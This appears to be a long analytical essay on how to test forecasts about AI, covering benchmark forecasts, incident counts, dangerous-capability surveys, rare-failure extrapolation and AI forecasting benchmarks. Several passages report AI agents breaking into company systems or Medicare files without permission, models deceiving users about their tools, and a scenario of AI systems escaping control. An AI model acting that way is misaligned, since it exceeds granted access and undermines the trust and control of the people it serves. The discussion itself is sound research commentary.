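The most useful part of a test would be to compare the developer's forecasts with those of an outside panel. The panel would answer the same questions on the same day, much as participants did in the survey Epoch AI analysed. Suppose the panel gives an event a 40% chance and the developer gives it 70%. On the logarithmic score, the developer does 0.81 bits better than the panel if the event happens and one bit worse if it doesn't. Over many such questions, the developer would have the higher total score if more than about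 55% of the events happened. An encompassing test could then show whether the panel's forecast adds information to the developer's.

Even if a developer's staff clearly beat the panel, that wouldn't prove inside knowledge was the reason, since they might be better forecasters in general. Each developer should therefore forecast its rivals' models too. If Anthropic's staff beat the panel on Claude but not on OpenAI's models, their advantage probably comes from what they know about Claude. If they beat the panel by the same margin on both, the advantage probably comes from general skill or a better sense of the trend. Companies can still tune a model to the chosen benchmark, so the grader should keep some test problems secret until the model is finished.

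Developers and the expert panel probably disagree on many questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what company leaders have said about imminent superintelligence. Comparing the two groups' forecasts on several dozen benchmark questions that resolve within a year could show whether developers know something the panel doesn't.

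## How can forecasts of AI incidents and dangerous capabilities be tested?

New benchmark scores come out every few weeks, so we can soon check most forecasts of them. Forecasts of AI incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's computers, are harder to test. Incidents are rare, and the people who know about one may not disclose it for months. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help a novice make a virus, have a further difficulty because the developer often decides whether its own model has the capability.

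### Scoring events with a 1% chance

If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none will happen and an 8% chance that three or more will. If three happen, her forecasts will look too low by a factor of three.

Comparing her with a rival who says 0.1% every time only helps a little. There is a 37% chance that no event happens, in which case the rival gets the better score under both the Brier and the logarithmic rule, despite being the worse forecaster. If one event happens, she wins under both rules, but her average Brier score is 0.0099 and the rival's is 0.0100, which most readers would call a tie. Her average logarithmic penalty is 0.081 bits and the rival's is 0.101, about 25% higher. Even someone who says 0% every time would get a Brier score of only 0.01 in this case, though their logarithmic penalty would be infinite.

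Many forecasts of disasters concern a single event. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that by the end of 2026 some group of AI systems would be beyond anyone's control, even the American military's. If that doesn't happen, she will have given the outcome a probability of 99.5%, only 1.05 times the 95% given by someone who forecast a 5% chance.

We can learn more by testing forecasts of the steps that lead to the disaster. Cotra wrote that most of the risk came from AI research becoming fully automated partway through the year, and she put the chance of full automation by the end of the year at 10%. A few dozen forecasts near 10% would reveal a large bias. But her two numbers imply that AI systems would escape control in about one in twenty of the cases where research became automated, and nobody can test that estimate until automation happens.

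### Forecasting a count

For incidents that happen several times a year, it makes more sense to forecast how many there will be. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of exactly k in a year follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) ÷ k!

A forecast rate of four incidents a year gives a 2% chance of none and a 5% chance of eight or more. We can score such a forecast with the logarithmic rule.

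Incidents often share a cause, though. In May 2026, one of Google's Gemini models got into three companies, which could count as one incident or three. If every cause produced three incidents and the average were still four a year, the chance of none would be 26% and the chance of eight or more would be 15%. A forecaster who ignored this clustering would see such extreme years far more often than predicted. The settlement rule should therefore define what counts as one incident, and the forecast should allow for clusters.

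The number of incidents also depends on how much people use AI. If a forecaster expects four incidents and there are eight, agents may have been more dangerous than she thought, or companies may have run agents twice as often as she expected. She should forecast the rate per million agent runs and the number of runs separately, so we can tell which forecast was wrong.

### Incidents that become public late

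The Gemini case was confirmed only in September, four months after it happened. An OpenAI agent gained access to Australian Medicare files in June, and that also became public in September. If a forecasting platform had asked whether either event would happen by the end of June and settled the question from public reports in July, it would have wrongly recorded a no and credited the forecasters who said "probably not".

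When a question settles early, forecasters have to predict whether an incident will both happen and become public by then. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of an incident, and expects 40% of such incidents to become public before the question settles, should answer 12%. A reader who takes 12% as the chance of an incident will be badly misled. It is better to set two dates, one by which the incident must happen and a later one, perhaps a year on, by which it must be public.

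When a forecast is about the number of incidents, we can estimate how many have happened but not yet been reported. Insurers do this with claims, and epidemiologists with cases of disease. The table shows a hypothetical record of AI incidents as of the end of September.

| When the incidents happened | Known at the end of that quarter | Known one quarter later | Known two quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
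| January to March | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| April to June | 6 | 10 | |
| July to September | 5 | | |

The latest figures are 10, 10 and 5, but they show no sign that incidents fell over the summer once they are adjusted for how counts grow after the first report. The combined count in the first two rows grew from 10 to 18 during the following quarter, a factor of 1.8. The count in the first row then grew by another factor of 1.25. Applying these factors gives 12.5 incidents for April to June and about 11 for July to September.

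The correction assumes that reporting delays stay the same. If a new law made companies report within days, the first column would already be nearly complete and the correction would overestimate the total. No correction based on delays can recover incidents that never become public or that the company never notices.

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and groups the reports that concern the same event. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both depend on press coverage, so the number of entries can double because more journalists are covering AI. A single faked photograph and a fraud with thousands of victims may each count as one entry. Neither database records how often people used AI without harm, so forecasters can't use either to calculate how often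 AI use leads to an incident.

The overlap between two incident databases gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed. If one has 60 incidents, the other has 40, and 20 appear in both, then the first contains half of the incidents in the second. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is about 120. The true total is probably higher, because incidents with a lot of press coverage are likely to appear in both.

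### OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 avoided some of these problems by asking about official ratings. OpenAI rated how dangerous its models were in several areas, and participants gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. Epoch AI reports that all three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of

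(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 = 0.2575

This is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But if the forecast probabilities were correct and the questions independent, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of bad forecasting.

The score depends more on the organisers' decisions than on the forecasts. The persuasion question lapsed when OpenAI dropped the category. The median forecast on it was 40%, so a no would have lowered the average score to 0.233, better than the coin toss, and a yes would have raised it to 0.283. The CBRN question nearly lapsed too. In May 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, expected to call it ambiguous because OpenAI's new framework tracked biological and chemical risks differently, but the organisers eventually settled it as a yes. Without it, the crowd's average score would have been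 0.14.

People forecasting the CBRN rating had to guess how the organisers would treat such a change. In Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), a copy of the same question, nine forecasters put the chance at 40%. Metaculus later showed 10%. Some forecasters may have become less worried about biology, while others may have doubted that the question could resolve yes under the new framework.

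The wording also misled people. A model would reach the "high" CBRN level if it helped an expert to develop a novel threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. According to Epoch AI, many participants argued that truly novel threats would be hard for AI. They seem to have been right, but OpenAI raised the rating because of the second condition. Some participants also expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report a higher risk, so a low forecast could reflect a view about the company rather than its models. Asking separately whether a model will pass an independent test and whether OpenAI will raise its rating would distinguish these views.

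### When would AI match virologists?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Virologists wrote the test's 322 questions from problems in their own labs. Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

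This error came partly from misjudging what models could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* dates the first AI scores above those of human virologists to February 2024. Beating the best team is harder, but respondents who knew how well existing models performed would hardly have predicted that it would take until after 2030. A forecasting survey about a dangerous capability should begin by measuring what current models can do and showing respondents the results.

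Experts in the survey also estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. In another scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimated risk was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies adopted safeguards and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers. We can't tell whether 0.3% or 1.5% is closer by watching for such an epidemic, because about 190 years would have to pass without one for the evidence to favour the lower number by a factor of ten.

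A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, must think there is at most a 20% chance that AI will match them, because otherwise the overall risk would exceed 0.3%. Once o3 matched the virologists, that forecaster should have raised their overall forecast to about 1.5%. We can test whether forecasters mean their conditional forecasts by asking them again after the condition is met.

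Evidence suggests they may not. Late in 2025 the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in the same year, and the median was again 0.3%. The two groups may have disagreed from the start, so this is not a strict test.

Forecasts in the second survey erred in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 respondents, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, to predict the results of an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some novices, chosen at random, had access to AI models, while the rest had only the internet.

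| Success on all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Of the 153 participants, about five succeeded without AI and about four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out that AI helped somewhat. They are also compatible with the median forecast of 12% for the internet-only group, but the forecast of 27% for the group with AI was clearly too high. Parry and colleagues think the ranking of the forecasters is robust, because superforecasters ranked lowest and virologists highest in over 75% of resampled versions of the data. I am less convinced, because the order was different in nearly a quarter of them.

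Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial is repeated in 2026, and 11% if it is repeated in 2030. A new trial could test these forecasts.

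### Extrapolating from a small test

A developer might test a model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to people who will send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures that are too rare to show up in the test. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer will show the bad behaviour. For example, a model may refuse a request for a chlorine gas recipe when tested but still comply one time in a thousand.

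Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. A thousand prompts are enough to estimate Q(1,000) roughly, but not Q(100,000). To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a straight line:

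log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, then set the share to 1/n to find Q(n), so −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose −log Q(n) is 8 for a hundred prompts and 4 for a thousand, using natural logarithms. The worst prompt in a hundred then works 0.03% of the time, and the worst in a thousand works 1.8% of the time. If the halving continues, the worst in 10,000 will work 14% of the time and the worst in 100,000 will work 37%.

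They tested this on Claude models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

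The 72% and the factor of 50 together imply that some forecasts were very inaccurate. Even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors were small in absolute terms, but the ratio matters to a developer concerned about one-in-a-million failures.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, but it's still a bias. Jones and colleagues gave no intervals, so we can't assess calibration. They also drew the prompts for the small and large tests from the same generated set, whereas real attackers change their prompts when a model refuses.

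### Comparing predictions with real deployments

OpenAI has gone a step further and compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. An AI grader then counted how often the new replies misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about its tools, and fixed the predictions before looking at the outcomes. (The predictions did include an improvement to the method made after the release.)

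Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. A forecast of "no change" would therefore probably also correlate strongly with the outcome.

Williams and colleagues made that comparison for GPT-5.4. The simulation beat "no change" on 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average (p = 0.66). It won on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, as they point out, but on only three of the other nine. The first group is selected by outcome, so "no change" is bound to be wrong on every category in it, and a safety team can't know beforehand which group a category will fall into. More encouragingly, when a rate changed by that much, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise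 or fall 84% of the time, which "no change" can't do at all.

The largest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which a model runs a superficial web search as if the search tool were a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and there were 35.2. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. These differences explained most of the large errors. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

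Their main tests apply the logarithmic rule to the observed counts. This suits rare events because it allows for luck. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 will contain no cases 37% of the time, and a ratio of predicted to observed rates would make this look like a huge error. However, the rule gives most weight to common behaviour. In 100,000 replies, the penalty for the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking is about 106 bits. Predicting 500 cases of something that happens 1,000 times is a twofold miss, but the penalty is about 280 bits. A developer worried about rare and serious failures should therefore report the score for each category as well as the average.

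Outsiders without access to private conversations can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations, but it may contain no cases of much rarer behaviours.

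Both methods work best on ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll's method had errors about 37 times larger on the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than on the rest. Williams and colleagues' main study left out all business traffic and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so it provides little evidence about incidents like the one with the Medicare files.

Developers could forecast agents' attempts as well as their successes. If agents try to get into systems without permission 50 times for every success, a year with four break-ins would contain about 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, chance alone would make their number vary by about 7%, compared with 50% for the break-ins. A developer that registered its predicted number of attempts before each release and published the actual number afterwards would soon have a record of forecasts to score, although it would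 still have to estimate how often attempts succeed.

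## Do AI forecasters' scores show that they can forecast AI progress?

AI systems can answer hundreds of forecasting questions a week at little cost, so they build up a track record much faster than people do. The best systems now do about as well as very good human forecasters on two public benchmarks that score forecasts of real-world events. But AI is only one of many subjects on these benchmarks, and most of the questions scored so far settled within months.

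### How the two benchmarks work

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, issues 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates the other half, called dataset questions, from templates and regularly updated figures on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia pages. Systems on the main leaderboard may search the web and combine several models. For market questions, the benchmark also gives them the market price from ten days before the forecast is due.

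The human comparison group is 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have mostly answered other questions since then, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's Brier score. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. For dataset questions, it has to estimate the difficulty from how well the models did. The two types of question get equal weight. A new system waits 50 days before it joins the main leaderboard because early rankings are unstable.

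Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, after running similar contests since 2024. One part ranks AI models given the same prompt. Another compares the best AI systems ("bots") with ten of the site's professional forecasters ("Pros") on the same questions. The bots can't see the Pros' answers.

In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. The Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus used the other questions to choose the ten best bots, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky answers to the 99 questions used to compare bots with Pros. It then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes/no questions.

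The score is the bots' logarithmic score minus the Pros'. On a yes/no question, it equals 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. If the bots gave the outcome 50% and the Pros gave it 61%, the bots score about −20.

### Does "no significant difference" mean equal?

The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the Pros. The interval in the table is calculated from the p-value that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports for the last season.

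| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be luck, but it is less clear whether the bots have caught up. The summer p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would occur 93.5% of the time. The result fits equal skill very well, but it also fits a six-point lead for either team. Although the summer gap was smaller than the spring one, the summer result is weaker evidence of equal skill because its interval is wider.

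To show that two teams are equal for practical purposes, we must choose the largest gap that wouldn't matter and show that the whole interval lies within it. Neither season could establish a gap of less than three points. If scores vary as much from question to question as they did in spring, we would need about 650 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of two points.

The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each side had an even chance of winning each question. That doesn't prove the Pros were the better forecasters, because someone who says 99% when the true probability is 90% will beat a rival who says 90% nine times in ten and lose badly the tenth time. The bots' wins in spring tended to be larger, so the two groups' average scores were close.

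Individual results favour the Pros more clearly. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. A bot team's score also depends heavily on which bots are included. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

The two teams have also become more alike, as the spread of scores across questions fell by more than half between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. One possible reason is that the Pros use AI too. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved their accuracy by 24% to 28%. If Pros rely on AI for much of their research, the contest partly measures what a skilled person can add to an AI system.

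The evidence from ForecastBench that AI systems equal superforecasters is less direct. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 in the comparison with them. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

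*The copier line*, a forum post from August, gives scores that show how uncertain that ranking is. Cassi's Brier score was better than the market price's by 0.0220, and the superforecasters' was better by 0.0173. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% interval for Cassi's lead over the superforecasters runs from about −0.02 to +0.03. At the low end, Cassi would trail the superforecasters by more than they beat the market. The institute acknowledged that the intervals overlap and said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

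### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's first objection in *Not So Fast* is to the human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The superforecasters answered once, two years earlier, largely alone and with little chance to update. In practice they discuss questions and revise their answers, and earlier experiments found that teams beat individuals.

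The published index can also mislead people who compare its values from different dates. *The copier line* notes that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although they had made no new forecasts. The index adds the average difficulty of all settled market questions to each forecaster's adjusted score, and that average had risen by 37%.

Good Judgment also objects that some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases, much like the dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds a superforecaster's objection that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

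FutureEval avoids several of these problems because people and bots answer the same new questions, and Metaculus uses separate questions to pick the bot team. It is therefore better evidence that AI systems have almost caught up with top forecasters. However, it doesn't address the point about teamwork, and Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* argues that Metaculus's Pros are not superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should at least replace the two-year-old baseline.

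The speed of this progress surprised most forecasters, including the superforecasters. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. A linear trend that the institute fitted in October 2025 projected parity in November 2026. Because parity is not the same as beating the baseline, none of these forecasts is clearly wrong yet, but the trend line looks closest so far.

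### When the system already knows the answer

Many earlier claims that AI had matched top forecasters came from backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened. Backtests are quick and cheap to run, but they can leak the outcome. The model may have seen it in training, or a search may return an article written or edited after the event. Paleka and colleagues showed that selecting only settled questions can also reveal the answer.

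Metaculus reviews a system by Phan and colleagues that got a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The system's raw score was 0.0999, and it beat the crowd only after a calibration adjustment that the crowd's forecasts did not receive. Another research group informally reported that the result did not hold on different questions. Wrong dates in Google's search results may also have exposed the system to some of the answers.

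Even a few leaked answers can make an AI forecaster appear to beat human superforecasters. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. A system whose true score was 0.111 would get 0.108 if it learned the answers to 3% of the questions, assuming those were of average difficulty. The developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but a system may read many results per question. If it read 20 and the leaks were spread at random, 28% of questions would include at least one. Many leaked pages may not reveal the answer, so this doesn't prove that the score was inflated, but a 1.65% leak rate isn't low enough to rule it out.

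Telling a model to ignore information about the outcome doesn't work well. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore this information and models that didn't have it. The reliable remedy is to ask the question before anyone knows the answer, as ForecastBench and FutureEval do.

### Did the systems add anything to the market price?

Live questions prevent leakage, but a system can still score well by repeating the market price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. The correlation alone doesn't show that the model copied those prices, because a model that reached the same conclusions independently would also agree with the market.

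A more revealing experiment runs ForecastBench's own models, which have no search tools, on the same questions with and without the price. *The copier line* reports a typical score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models had very little useful information of their own, and their changes to the price made the forecasts worse.

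The same post's main result is that 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. This result depends on how the pseudonymous poster made the comparison. For each entry, the poster averaged the difference between its Brier score and the market's, used an ordinary bootstrap to get a margin of error, and applied a correction that limits false discoveries to about 5%.

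The test compares entries with the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt, so the post isn't quite right to call it a comparison with the price the entries "were handed". On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the older price would therefore appear to lose to the market. The institute told the poster that it uses the newer price because systems on the main leaderboard can look up current information, which is a reasonable standard for those systems.

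In a separate count in the post, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no better than a copy of the older price would have. This comes closer to measuring whether systems improved on what they were given, but it doesn't account for luck. The 442 is probably somewhat too high as well, because drawing questions one at a time treats related questions as independent. Even so, most entries clearly added little or nothing to the older price.

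Only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) passed the test before the correction. The post argues that they don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. This argument is good for the superforecasters, who had their reputation before any of the questions were asked, but weak for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it ranked high on largely the same data.

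*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, uses a form of encompassing test to measure how much a model's forecast adds to the market price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds and 370,972 forecasts, adding a model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. This gain didn't grow from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 models. Adding a superforecaster's forecast raised the probability by about 9%, but that figure comes from only one round.

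The preprint comes from developers of forecasting systems, and most of its data is on ordinary models with standard prompts. Systems with more elaborate research tools did slightly better, but the preprint presents that evidence as fragile. Combining market prices with forecasts from the AIA Forecaster, which searches repeatedly, was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the result for ordinary models may not apply to the best systems.

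Betting profits would be another sign that a system forecasts better than the market. Hindustan Times reports that the startup FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio, and that a developer of the Preseen forecasting system had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it was selected from the results of a very large number of traders. We'd need the results of everyone who bets with AI to know how much of that return was due to skill.

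### From general questions to AI progress

A system that adds information to election or share prices may still be poor at forecasting AI. Neither the institute's July announcement nor Metaculus's spring analysis gives a separate score for AI questions. Metaculus lists AI as one of 17 subjects in FutureEval, but breaks down its results by type of question rather than by subject. If the 99 shared questions were spread evenly across subjects, about six would be about AI. With the usual variation between questions, the 95% interval for their average score would extend almost 20 points in each direction, which is too wide to be informative.

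Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with the institute's staff, says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Some of the people interviewed see no special problem, because they think AI results are so closely related that the misses amount to one large error, which needn't continue. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, which is to start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, works badly when progress is fast.

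At least one benchmark includes that method in its instructions. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots says that "the world changes slowly most of the time" and that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This is sensible advice for most questions about treaties or elections, but "no change" is nearly always the wrong forecast for next year's record benchmark score. Running the bots on AI questions with and without that advice would show how much of their tendency to favor the status quo comes from the prompt.

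Prompting a model to assume fast progress is a poor substitute because, according to the institute's staff, the model then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies for each one.

AI forecasters may also have outdated information about AI. A model's training data ends months before people use it, so the data may not cover the systems the model has to forecast. METR estimated that time horizons grow sixfold in nine months, a rate few economic statistics match. At that rate, a model whose training data ended nine months ago would start from one-sixth of the current figure if it used the latest record in that data.

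Searching for current results helps, provided the system searches when it needs to. Metaculus cites Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions about the news. Models' performance on its true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Giving them current articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. We could directly measure how outdated knowledge affects forecasts about AI by asking a system the same AI questions with and without a short list of the latest models and their scores.

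The scored questions also have shorter lead times than forecasts of AGI in the 2030s. The spring FutureEval questions all settled between January and May 2026. In the superforecasters' ForecastBench round, 33 of the 90 market questions still hadn't settled after two years, so the record is missing many of the longest-range ones. Good scores over a few months are weak evidence about AGI forecasts, whether the forecaster is an AI system or a person.

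### Conditional questions

Someone deciding on AI policy usually wants a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a serious AI incident if governments pause the training of large models. About a year before Astral Codex Ten described the results, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed to partly misunderstand what a condition was. The people interviewed expected gradual improvement, and the institute is working on a new test.

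Accurate conditional forecasts can still mislead policymakers. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of turning out to be dangerous. Governments would pause training 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't. A pause would cut the risk of a serious incident from 60% to 40% in the dangerous case and from 10% to 5% in the safe case. The correct conditional forecasts are a 32% chance of an incident with a pause and 14% without one. The pause lowers the risk in both cases, but it looks harmful because governments mostly choose it when AI is dangerous.

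Researchers can't observe what would have happened in real history under the other choice, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play it many times to see how often each outcome follows. They can score a system's causal forecasts against those frequencies. The comparison between its ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may apply to the real world better than the scores themselves, though nobody has yet checked whether it applies to questions about AI.

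## How well do AI systems predict their own performance?

An AI system might have an advantage over every other forecaster in predicting whether it will succeed at its current task. These forecasts are also quick to check. A coding agent can predict its results on 500 tasks in the morning, and by evening we can know how often it was right. If the predictions are good, people can use them to decide which jobs to give an agent and which of its work to inspect.

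We can ask a system to predict its own performance at several points. Before it attempts a task, we can ask how likely it is to succeed, given only the task's description. During a long task, we can ask again after every step. Once it has given an answer, we can ask how likely that answer is to be correct. We can also describe a whole test and ask the system to predict its score.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models for the probability that an answer they had written was true. They also trained models to predict, before trying a question, whether they knew the answer. Large models did both fairly well if the question was in the right format. Their advance predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question, but were less well calibrated there. Those models mostly answered short questions, whereas a current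 agent may take a hundred steps, any of which can go wrong.

### Good discrimination with bad probabilities

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. It gives itself a 95% chance on each of five tasks and solves four of them. It gives itself a 75% chance on each of the other five and solves one.

Its average prediction is 85% and its success rate is 50%, so it is overconfident by 35 percentage points. This difference measures bias.

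AI researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the success has the higher prediction in 16 of the 25 possible pairs of a success and a failure, the predictions are equal in eight, and the failure has the higher prediction in one. The AUROC is therefore (16 + 4) ÷ 25, or 0.8, which is good. But the model's Brier score is 0.32, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%.

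We can also evaluate predictions by the decisions they lead to. If the model earns a dollar for each success and loses a dollar for each failure, it should take every task on which its chance of success is above 50%. Its predictions are all above 50%, so it takes all ten tasks and breaks even. If it took only the five tasks it rated at 95%, it would earn $3, and with perfect foresight it would earn $5. The model therefore already has most of the information it needs, but it has to learn that it succeeds on only 80% of the tasks it rates at 95% and 20% of those it rates at 75%.

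AUROC depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Almost any model could tell its likely successes from its likely failures on a test that mixes primary-school sums with unsolved problems, but the same model might do little better than chance if every task were about equally hard.

### Predictions before a coding task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks in a separate run. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons before replying could solve the task first and then report the result instead of predicting it.

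Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to make this distinction better, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. But most of the Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the non-Claude models.

In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row and could decline any of them. For each job it accepted, a model earned $1 if its code was correct and lost $1 if it was incorrect. The models could solve half of the tasks, so a model that accepted every job would break even on average, and one that predicted its own success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. After each accepted job, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

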